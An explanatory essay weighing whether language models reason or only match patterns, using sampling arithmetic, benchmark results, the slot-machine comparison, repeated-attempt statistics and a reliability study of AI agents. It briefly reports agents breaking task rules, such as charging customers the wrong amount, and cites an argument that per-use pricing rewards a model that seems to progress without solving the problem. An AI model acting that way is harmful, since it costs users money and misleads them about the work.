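# Are language models generally intelligent, or do they only match patterns?

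## How language models produce answers, and what is in dispute

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly working out what could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Developers make a language model by adjusting a huge number of internal values, called weights, until the program continues human writing well. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, researchers and ordinary users have disagreed about whether such programs are becoming generally intelligent or only match patterns from their training text.

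Two facts from 2026 show why the disagreement persists. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). A few months earlier, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, gave nine models questions that look like well-known riddles but have plain answers. One goes roughly like this: a basket holds six eggs, five people take an egg each, and one egg is still there, so how can that be? Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier version of Claude, got about 99% of the real riddles right and only about 30% of the plain ones. (It answered straight away, without writing out a long working first.)

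### From text to the next token

The same basic procedure produces both the proof and the blunders. Software first cuts the text into tokens. These are often whole words, but *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) explains that they can also be parts of words or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, passes those numbers through many layers of arithmetic, and ends with one score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds that token to the end of the text and repeats the whole calculation on the longer text, so an answer of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds.

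The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, uses the unfinished sentence "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…" Words like "deserved" and "expected" should be likely here, and "grapes" very unlikely. Suppose, to keep the sums small, that these are the only three candidates and that the model has given them scores of 3, 2 and −1. Softmax gives token *i*, with score *z*ᵢ, the probability

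*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over all the candidates and *T* is the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more or less random. At a temperature of 1, the three exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 0.4, which add up to 27.8, so "deserved" gets 20.1/27.8, or 72%. Halving the temperature doubles every score before the exponential, which stretches the gaps between them.

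| Next word | Score | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| deserved | 3 | 72.1% | 88.1% |
| expected | 2 | 26.5% | 11.9% |
| grapes | −1 | 1.3% | 0.03% |

"Grapes" turns up about once in 76 draws at the higher temperature and about once in 3,400 at the lower one. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so software always takes the token with the highest score. Above zero, two runs on the same prompt can select different tokens at any step, and each then continues from different text.

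Temperature does not affect whether the most probable token is correct. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) asked seven models whether someone who wants their car cleaned should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but six of the seven gave "walk" the higher probability. For those six, each model's average difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities fell between 2.2 and 13.8, equivalent to odds for walking of about nine to one and a million to one respectively. Halving the temperature would raise nine to one to roughly eighty to one, making the wrong answer more consistent.

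### Pretraining and what comes after it

The scores come from training, and the first and largest stage is pretraining. The model receives a stretch of real text with the next token hidden and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A training program then compares these probabilities with the token that followed in the text. The usual measure of error is the log loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the true token. In the example above, at a temperature of 1, the loss is 0.33 if the real text continues with "deserved", 1.33 if it continues with "expected" and 4.33 if it continues with "grapes". The training program calculates which weights contributed to the error and adjusts them slightly so that the true token becomes more probable. GPT-3, a model from 2020, had about 175 billion weights.

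A model that has only been pretrained continues documents and does not yet work well as an assistant. Given a question, it may well produce five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. So developers train it further. In one method, described in The Yale Review essay, human workers choose the best of several responses to the same prompt, and developers use those choices to make similar responses more likely.

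Another method, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, doesn't need people to judge each response or show the model how to solve the problem. The model attempts a maths or programming problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes responses like the successful ones more likely. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, credit part of the recent gains in reasoning to a version called group relative policy optimization, which compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If two of eight attempts are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the right attempts and lowers that of the tokens in the wrong ones, in proportion to those differences.

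This kind of training made reasoning mode practical. In this mode, a model writes out its working at length before it answers. Each token of the working becomes input for the next round of arithmetic, so the model can write down an intermediate result and use it later. It can also use many more rounds on a hard problem than on an easy one.

In an agent, the model writes a command, such as an instruction to run some code or search a database. Other software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Sometimes the tool is an automatic checker, a program that tests whether an output is correct. Programmers have long used test suites for this, and mathematicians have Lean, a language in which they can write a proof precisely enough for a computer to verify every step. In August 2026 Anthropic described a result about the Riemann zeta function that Claude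 had reached while trying unsuccessfully to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude and a staff member then produced a version in Lean, which passed the standard validation tool. People still have to make sure that the formal statement is the theorem they meant. Experts had already checked the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

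### "It only predicts the next word"

Pretraining rewards language models for predicting the next token, and they produce their output one token at a time. People often dismiss them as "just predicting the next token", which is partly right. But reinforcement learning has since shifted the models' token probabilities, which now reflect both what a human author would be likely to write next and what tended to lead to a right answer.

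The word "only" is the bigger problem. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) accepts that models are trained to predict the next token but objects to reducing them to that. By the same reasoning, one could say the models merely crunch numbers, which is also true in a sense but explains even less.

A small example helps separate the format of a model's output, one predicted token after another, from the computation that produces it. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. The model uses only 17 tokens: the fifteen tiles, the empty square and a full stop that means "solved". Each training sentence lists a scrambled board and then the moves that solve it, so the model learns to predict moves by predicting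 the next token. The puzzle has about ten trillion solvable starting boards, far too many to memorise, so a model that got the moves right for every board would need some method of solving the puzzle. A given model may instead have learned a method that works only on some boards, and Bhatia uses the exercise to show how odd failures arise.

*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) proves that even very simple next-token predictors can approximate any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, if their training examples include the intermediate steps. Malach calls the number of steps a function requires its length complexity. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that training on one token at a time can teach recurrent neural networks, one class of model, more than short-range patterns. Reducing their next-token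 loss leads them to produce longer stretches of text that a test with limited computing power cannot distinguish from real text.

The two theorems show that a model could be reasoning even though it predicts tokens. Predicting tokens does not prove that it is reasoning, however, since a table of memorised answers could also be output one token at a time. The theorems do not establish what Claude or ChatGPT has learned.

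### The two positions

Sceptics argue that a person who can do research mathematics can also do a child's word problem, so a model that can do the first but fails at the second probably isn't doing what the person does. They think it produces something that resembles good answers to similar-looking questions, which works well until a question looks similar but is different. Some compare using a model to playing a slot machine, because the same action sometimes succeeds and sometimes doesn't. Mitchell grants that these systems can assist or even replace human intelligence in some domains, but points out that people learn by acting on the world with a body and caring what happens, while a model has had only text to predict. She quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning, who wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence".

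The other side argues from the models' successes and from what predicting text well requires. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that a network which learns to predict words accurately has to learn about the world and the people behind the words. On this view a silly mistake doesn't show that reasoning is absent, since people make silly mistakes too. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) compares the models' slips on altered riddles with the Moses illusion. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say two, although they know that it was Noah. Similarly, Wu and colleagues went back to cases in which models had gone along with an impossible task, and asked about the underlying facts without the misleading story. The models could often supply the common sense that they had failed to apply. Some people accept points from both sides. Sutskever,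 for example, said in late 2025 that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

### Benchmarks, and four questions in one

Much of the evidence on both sides comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items meant to measure a particular ability. GSM8K, for example, has more than eight thousand school maths problems. Benchmark scores are easy to over-interpret, partly because a model's training data may contain the test questions or close copies of them, a problem called contamination. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. Fascendini and colleagues tested for contamination directly by giving models the first 40% of each real riddle and asking for the rest word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 43% of the riddles almost verbatim.

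The choice of questions can also make a score misleadingly low. The best of the 12 models that Wu and colleagues tested avoided the traps in only 54.8% of items. But the researchers had built the collection to expose weaknesses, keeping questions that a strong model got wrong, so the score is weak evidence of how often those weaknesses appear in everyday use.

The dispute, as people usually put it, combines four questions: how dependable the models are, what process produces their answers, how general their ability is, and where progress leads. Even a perfect benchmark could not settle the dispute in this form, because answering one question does not necessarily answer the others.

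*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy. The top five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to get every repeat and every close variant of a question right, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. This unreliability is a problem for anyone who wants to leave a task to a model unattended, but it doesn't show how the model reached its answers, right or wrong.

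Accuracy is a poor guide to how a model reaches its answers. Mitchell recalls a network from 2018 that was very good at classifying skin lesions as benign or malignant, though its method was at least partly useless. It was more likely to label a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph, because rulers appeared more often in the training pictures of malignant lesions.

Generality is the range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, that a system can handle. A chess program plays chess very dependably but can do nothing else. Language models have a far wider range, but they do well on some tasks and fail on similar or easier ones, a pattern called jaggedness. These gaps can narrow. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July 2026 Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. On SimpleBench, a set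 of over 200 everyday reasoning and trick questions, a model listed as "Claude Fable" scored 81.9%, compared with 83.7% for people. The human score comes from only nine participants, and the site has since crossed out its claim that people beat every model tested.

A failure today is evidence against future models only if there is reason to think that further training can't fix it. LeCun and Browning offered such a reason in 2022, but it concerned systems trained on language alone. Developers now also train models by checking whether their code runs and their answers are correct, so even if the argument is sound, it may not apply to the models in use in 2026.

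## The comparison with a slot machine

People who compare a language model to a slot machine sometimes mean more than that its results vary. Some are also thinking of the person pulling the handle or the company that owns the machine. The comparison predates the coding agents that made it popular. Willison (2023) quoted a passage by Sam Bleckley about people who make pictures with AI image generators. Their prompts are often enormous, and whole ideas in them, such as a mystical dragon, never appear in the picture. Bleckley thought these users were playing a gacha game, a video game in which players pay for a random prize, or working "a picture-making slot machine". They keep going until they win something, usually a striking image that isn't the one they asked for.

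Programmers now compare coding agents to slot machines. Glyph (2025), in *The Futzing Fraction*, argued that people remember the jackpots and forget the coins. Losing ten minutes to a useless answer is a minor annoyance, but a prompt that finishes a four-hour job is thrilling, and the user may not notice having already spent six hours on ten-minute prompts. Cory Doctorow retold the essay in Pluralistic's *LLMs are slot-machines* and suggested that it might explain why people's accounts of the same tools differ so much. He also cited Reg Braithwaite's point that a company that charges for each pull of the handle has an incentive "not to solve your problem with a single pull", but to seem to be making progress.

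*Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (Thomas, 2026) focuses on how a loss can feel like a win. Vibe coding means having a model write large amounts of code, often code that nobody intends to read. On some modern slot machines, a player can bet 20 cents, get 15 back and hear celebratory noises. Thomas thinks a screen full of new code can also feel like a win, since the bugs may take weeks to show up. By April 2026 the comparison had reached the trade press. LeadDev's *The “just one more prompt” era is here* (2026) describes developers who keep prompting late into the night.

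Even Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code, makes this comparison. Its guide to how its staff use the tool includes a tip from its data scientists: "Treat it like a slot machine". They save their work, let Claude run for half an hour, and then either accept the result or discard it and start over. Starting over often works better than trying to correct the mistakes.

The comparison involves four claims: that results vary by chance, that good results look like bad ones, that users misjudge their odds, and that checking takes a lot of work. Any of them can be true without the others. A coin toss is random, for example, but everyone can see how the coin landed. A model might invent the same plausible legal citation every time, and the reader would still have to look it up. Braithwaite's separate point about sellers concerns their incentives. It isn't evidence that any company has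 made its model worse, and a seller also risks losing customers to a rival whose model needs fewer attempts.

### What an attempt costs

Glyph turns the complaint about checking into arithmetic. His "futzing fraction" (to futz is to fiddle about) compares the time it takes to get an acceptable result out of a model with the time the job would take by hand:

*FF* = (*W* + *I* + *C* + *E*) / (*P* · *H*)

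Here *H* is the average time a person would take unaided, *W* the time to write one prompt, *I* the time the model takes to run, and *C* the time a person spends checking the output. *E* converts the price of a run into the human time the same money would buy. *P* is the probability that the output of an attempt is good enough to finish the task without another prompt. The model saves time if the result is below 1 and wastes time if it is above 1.

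*P* is in the denominator because a person has to keep trying until something works. If each attempt succeeds with probability *P*, independently of the others, the average number of attempts up to the first success is 1/*P*. Glyph's example is a task that takes 45 minutes by hand. Each attempt with the model takes five minutes to write the prompt, one to run it and five to check the answer, plus a cost equal to about a second of someone's time, for a total of just over 11 minutes. If the chance of success is one in four, the person needs four attempts on average, or about 44 minutes, which is slightly faster than doing the task by hand. If it is one in five, the average rises to about 55 minutes, which is slower.

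Now suppose that an existing test suite or another program does the checking. Setting *C* to zero lowers the total time, but the formula still includes time for a person to write a new prompt for every attempt. If software reruns the same prompt until a result passes, the person writes once, waits, and perhaps spends five minutes reading the result that passed. The total time is then *W* + *C* + (*I* + *E*)/*P*. Dividing this by *H* gives the last column below.

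| Chance of success per attempt | Person checks every attempt | Program checks, person writes a new prompt each time | Program checks and reruns, person reads what passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 1 in 3 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 1 in 4 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| 1 in 5 | 1.22 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| 1 in 20 | 4.90 | 2.67 | 0.67 |

The model has to succeed on about 24% of attempts to break even if a person checks everything, but only 3% if a program checks and reruns.

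Glyph would say that five minutes is far too optimistic an estimate for checking. A model's wrong answers contain an expert's vocabulary, which defeats the shortcuts people normally use to spot someone who doesn't know the subject. He also imagines a junior programmer who believes a wrong answer, builds on it and eventually takes up a senior colleague's time as well. In his example, if checking took 17 minutes, using the model would be a net loss even if half of its attempts succeeded.

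### Whether users know their odds

*P* is hard to estimate from memory. *Gamblification*, a programmer's complaint about coding assistants, notes that slot machines are called "winning machines" in the writer's language, and suggests that the name "losing machines" would do less harm because it describes the usual outcome.

Some experimental evidence suggests that users overestimate what they gain. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment in which experienced open-source programmers listed tasks from their own projects and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one (METR 2026). Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. According to Thomas, the programmers believed that AI was making them 20% faster. This shows that people can be badly wrong about a tool they use every day. It doesn't show that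 they were wrong because they remembered the jackpots, since work may also seem quicker because it takes less effort.

METR got different results in a later experiment, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Returning developers needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but both confidence intervals include no effect. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because many of the developers and tasks that would benefit most from AI never entered the experiment. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

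The developers also seem to have had some idea of which tasks AI would speed up. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% over all the tasks, but 12% on those that the developers had predicted, before the draw, would go much faster with AI. The highest estimate for a single developer was 25%, though the highest estimate in any group is probably due in part to luck.

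Irregular rewards also lead to what a programmer who has built agents calls superstition in the blog post *Some thoughts on LLM coding*. Someone adds a sentence to a prompt, gets a better answer and concludes that the sentence caused the improvement. The post recommends distrusting such tips unless they come with data. Data support one odd-looking trick, pasting the whole prompt in twice, which improves the answers of some models. A model processes each token using only the text before it, so when it processes the beginning of the second copy, it can already use the end of the question from the first.

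### Counting repeated attempts

An average success rate doesn't distinguish a model that is sometimes unlucky from one that can't do some of the tasks at all. Suppose a model solves a particular task with probability *p*, and that its attempts are independent. It fails once with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is therefore

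pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

and the chance that all *k* attempts succeed is

pass^*k* = *p*ᵏ

Programmers use pass@k for code, where a test suite can pick out the attempt that worked. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which agents deal with simulated customers of a shop or an airline, introduced pass^k for jobs where consistency matters. To get a score for a whole benchmark, researchers work out these figures for each task and then average them, and the order matters. Compare two imaginary models that both succeed on half of all attempts:

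| Model | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves half the tasks, never the other half | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Solves every task half the time | 50% | 97% | 3% |

The 3% is (1/2)⁵, or 1/32, and the 97% is what remains.

Only the model that solves every task half the time behaves like a slot machine. With the all-or-nothing model, anyone whose first attempt fails should stop, because every later attempt at that task will fail too. Glyph's formula gives 0.49 for both models, since *P* is one half in each case, but a person who never gave up would be stuck forever on half of the tasks with the all-or-nothing model. In his example, another attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success on this task is above 11/45, the same 24% as before. Each failure is a reason to lower one's estimate of that chance, whereas a gambler who feels due for a win raises it.

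In practice researchers have to estimate pass@k and pass^k from a limited number of runs. If *c* out of *n* runs succeed, the usual method looks at every possible group of *k* runs and counts how many contain a success, or nothing but successes:

pass@*k* = 1 − (*n* − *c* choose *k*) / (*n* choose *k*)

pass^*k* = (*c* choose *k*) / (*n* choose *k*)

Ten runs with five successes give 45 possible pairs of runs. Ten pairs contain only failures and ten contain only successes, so pass@2 is 35/45, or 78%, and pass^2 is 10/45, or 22%. Putting 5/10 into the simpler formulas would give 75% and 25%. On average, those formulas underestimate pass@k and overestimate pass^k.

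### Up to ten thousand attempts

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave language models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. The title alludes to the theorem that a monkey typing at random for long enough would produce any given text. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems from software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. On competitive programming problems, the much smaller Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000.

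These models are long out of date, but their results show how much the chance of success can vary from problem to problem. Five attempts solved about 30% of the SWE-bench problems. If every problem had carried the same 15.9% chance on each attempt, five attempts would have solved 58% of them and 250 practically all. The model must therefore have had a good chance on some problems and almost none on others, which puts it somewhere between the two imaginary models above. Results also varied on school maths. Out of 128 GSM8K questions, a small Llama 3 model was right at least three-quarters of the time on 84, and no more than a tenth of the time on five.

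Most of the rare successes came from valid reasoning rather than lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the Llama model's solutions that reached the correct answer, and over 90% followed valid steps. Even on the five hardest questions, 11 of 15 solutions were sound, and three of the other four were for a question whose official answer was wrong.

A language model does far better than choosing tokens at random. Ten tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10⁴⁷ different sequences, so 10,000 random tries would almost certainly not produce a working program. If a model writes a working program once in 10,000 attempts, its training has already made nearly all the wrong sequences improbable. The model could still be relying on similarity to programs it has seen before, so its success doesn't show that it reasons.

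### Better odds or new abilities

Researchers also used repeated sampling to study what reinforcement learning adds. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers makes a model much more likely to solve a maths problem on the first attempt. But it might only raise the odds of an answer that the base model (the model before this training) could already give occasionally.

Yue, Chen and colleagues argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) that this is mostly what happens. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. The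 base models also gave the trained models' solutions a reasonable probability, which suggests that they could already produce those solutions.

The model could get some answers right by guessing. Answers in the AIME, an American school mathematics competition that much of this research uses, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's workings for the hardest AIME problems it had got right. Leaving out one ambiguous case, they found a valid solution for five of the six. Guessing is also a poor explanation for success at programming, because a random answer will hardly ever pass a test suite.

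Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* why ordinary training can stall. Group relative policy optimization compares each attempt at a problem with its group's average, so when a problem is slightly too hard and every attempt fails, there is no better attempt to reinforce and the model learns nothing from that problem.

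Cai and colleagues sampled each problem 256 times to find those near the limit of what a model could solve, trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then returned to reinforcement learning. After three such rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than for the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by 0.5 points. So the limit can move, but the teacher's solutions may be the cause. Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs, can extend what a model is able to solve. However, Cai and colleagues also cite work in which reinforcement learning itself moved the limit when training was longer and carefully controlled.

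Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked more closely at where the improvement comes from. They used a base model with four billion weights, a copy trained further with reinforcement learning, and 120 AIME problems. They also built a hybrid that sampled from the base model except where the two models ranked different tokens first. In those cases, about 4% of tokens, it used the trained model's choice.

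| Share of problems solved within | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 128 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 61.0% | 67.5% |

The trained model's lead over the base model disappears by 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would expect. Giving the base model a few of the trained model's tokens closes nearly all of the gap on a single attempt. The trained model tends to start with "Alright", and when Zhang and colleagues made the base model start with that one word, its score on a single attempt rose from 10.0% to 13.2%.

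This doesn't seem to work like a magic word that makes the slot machine pay out. The trained model also writes "Wait" a lot, but forcing the base model to do that at set points cut its score to 4.5%. Making the base model favour its more probable answers, which is similar to lowering the temperature but works on whole answers, didn't help on AIME either. The trained model had apparently learned which step to take when, even if the base model could already take each step. The hybrid's lead over the trained model at 256 attempts suggests that those choices can also help with problems the trained model doesn't solve itself. The hybrid's lead over the base model could still be chance, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that reinforcement learning created new solutions.

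All these experiments used fairly small models, so they don't show what much longer training does for the largest ones. Even if training only raises the odds of success, that can be a form of learning. A pianist who gets through a difficult passage once in fifty tries, and after a month's practice nearly every time, has learned something, though not a new piece. The practical difference is also large. With Glyph's figures, raising the success rate from one in 200 to one in two cuts the futzing fraction from 49 to 0.49.

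### From chance to intelligence

Consistency is a poor test of intelligence, so the variation in a model's answers does not establish the sceptical conclusion that nothing intelligent produces them. A lookup table, which stores a fixed reply to every question, would be perfectly consistent without working anything out. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw without changing the model's weights, so most of the models in the car wash test would then be wrong every time. Removing the draw would not make an unintelligent model intelligent, and an occasional second-choice word is a weak reason to deny that a model is intelligent.

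Unlike a slot machine's odds, which are the same for every player, a model's odds also depend on the question, as the GSM8K results show, and probably on the user. Anthropic's staff recommend writing detailed prompts and setting Claude up to test its own work so that it can catch mistakes.

The odds also change between releases. Dubach reports METR's estimates of the task length, measured by how long a person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. This was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. In 2025, Glyph assumed that *P* would start at about one half and go down from there. That no longer looks like a generous estimate for a 45-minute task of the kind METR uses, although METR notes that its tasks are cleaner than real work.

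Poker is a closer comparison, because the cards are random but the better player still tends to win over a long evening. This doesn't prove that the models are intelligent, and the unreliability of agents may still be evidence that they aren't. But that argument would have to be based on which tasks the agents fail and how, because randomness alone doesn't support either side.

### Finding the good answer

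The slot machine comparison holds up best where nobody can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Brown and colleagues tried a set of harder maths word problems with the small Llama 3 model. Within 100 attempts it had given the right answer at least once on 82.9% of the problems, and within 10,000 attempts on 98.44%. Without an answer key, someone still has to choose among the attempts. The researchers tried taking the most common answer, using a reward model (a second model that scores answers), and combining the two. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the score by less than a percentage point at best, from 40.50% to 41.41%. Voting gains little from the extra attempts because a right answer that comes up only twice in 10,000 will never win.

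An automatic checker solves much of this problem, which is one reason AI has done so well at finding proofs that Lean can verify. Ordinary software tests are less dependable and can reject a correct answer by chance. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that could give different results on the same code. In the competitive programming set, Brown and colleagues ran the tests on solutions already listed as correct, and for 35 of 122 problems at least one of those solutions failed.

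Many everyday requests have no test suite. Someone who asks for advice on a contract may get one excellent answer in a hundred, but needs to know a good deal about contracts to recognise it. Otherwise, they may settle for a worse one. Repeated attempts help more when an answer is easier to check than to find, such as the title of a half-remembered film.

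## Whether unreliable performance shows a lack of intelligence

Chance alone can't settle whether a model is intelligent, but the way agents fail might. The sceptical argument from unreliability runs as follows:

1. Language models fail unpredictably at tasks that they can do.
2. A system that understood a task would not fail at it unpredictably.
3. Therefore, language models do not understand the tasks that they can do.

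If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. Teachers reason similarly. When a pupil gets one subtraction right and an equally easy one wrong, they suspect that the pupil copied the right answer. Here, understanding a task means having a method that works across its cases, rather than a stock of answers that happens to fit some of them. Some philosophers think understanding requires more, but researchers can at least test for such a method.

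### Jagged intelligence

In an essay in The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell describes systems that do extremely well "until, often unexpectedly, they don't", that make bizarre mistakes, and that lack a sense of when to be confident. She points out that in people, one skill often predicts similar skills, which is partly why a bar exam is informative about a would-be lawyer. But the exam's value also depends on candidates not having memorised thousands of books, so a pass is weaker evidence about a model.

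Mitchell concludes that any world models these systems have (internal representations used to make predictions) "are not like ours". This claim is weaker than the claim that the systems understand nothing. She compares studying these systems to the work of psychologists who study babies and animals, and who spend years learning to design proper control experiments.

Other evaluations from 2026 also found jaggedness. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference code, the software that runs a model after training. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra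 at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

Some of these contrasts are less strange than they look. Checking a training run may be easier than writing inference code, in which case the agents did better on the easier job, as a person would. The Mythos 5 result is more puzzling, because following instructions seems easier than the programming that comes afterwards, at least to people, who learn to follow instructions long before they learn to program. Any system with a different history will look jagged to someone who ranks tasks by human difficulty. Jaggedness is good evidence for Mitchell's conclusion that the models differ from people, but it doesn't show that they have no working methods of their own.

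### The Princeton reliability study

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University measured how much the reliability of AI agents has improved. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo, and the newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The τ-bench set originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answer keys.

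Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, but runs can differ even then. Computers round their sums, so the result can depend on the order in which numbers are added, and a busy server may change that order. The small difference can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores the model picks.

To score consistency, the researchers started from the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. The variance is highest, at one quarter, when an agent succeeds half the time. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which equals (2*p* − 1)². Outcome consistency is the average of this over all *T* tasks:

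*C* = (1/*T*) Σₜ (2*p*ₜ − 1)²

A score of 1 means that every task always turns out the same way. Here are two imaginary agents with four tasks and five runs at each:

| | Successes on the four tasks | Average success | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 5, 5, 3, 0 | 65% | (1 + 1 + 0.04 + 1)/4 = 0.76 |
| Agent B | 4, 3, 3, 3 | 65% | (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04)/4 = 0.12 |

Agent A gets full marks for the task it always fails. The measure also gives slightly inflated scores with so few runs. An agent that tossed a fair coin on every task should score 0, but five tosses can't split evenly, so it would score 0.2 on average.

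Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Larger models were no more consistent as a group, and smaller ones often matched or beat them. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs vary more. Across runs, the agents tended to choose similar kinds of action but in a different order.

The researchers measured three other aspects of reliability. To test robustness, they made tools fail at random, changed data formats and had a model paraphrase each instruction five times. Most agents coped well when a tool timed out or returned an error. Many had more trouble with rewording, and the newest models had improved only modestly. Rewording should have made no difference, since an agent that can cancel a subscription should also be able to do so when the customer asks to end a plan.

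To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent, after it finished a task, how confident it was that it had succeeded. Calibration is the match between this stated confidence and actual success. An agent that reports 90% confidence on each of a hundred tasks but completes only 70 is off by 20 points. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, most of all in Claude, which partly answers Mitchell's complaint that the systems' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

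Even a well-calibrated model's confidence may not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. An agent that reports 70% confidence every time and succeeds on 70% of tasks is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which tasks it failed. The researchers therefore also compared successful attempts with failed ones and measured how often the successful attempt had higher confidence. By this measure, recent models had generally improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest did worse.

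The remaining aspect, safety, covers rule-breaking such as charging a customer the wrong amount. Recent models broke the rules less often. The researchers kept safety out of the overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster. That score, the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose a good deal more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

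Two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and the researchers tested each with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. Other scaffolds might give different results. A language model judged the safety violations and may have made mistakes. The choice of measures and their weights is also debatable. For example, a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be consistent but not very useful.

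Rabanser and colleagues measure reliability and draw no conclusion about intelligence. They do answer the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. They agree that a model that never fails would be reliable, but reply that no current model is close to that on realistic tasks, and that two models with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways.

These results support the premise that models fail unpredictably at tasks they can do, but they cast doubt on the premise that understanding rules out such failures. The smaller models were often at least as consistent as the larger ones, so if consistency were a sign of understanding, the smaller models would often understand at least as much.

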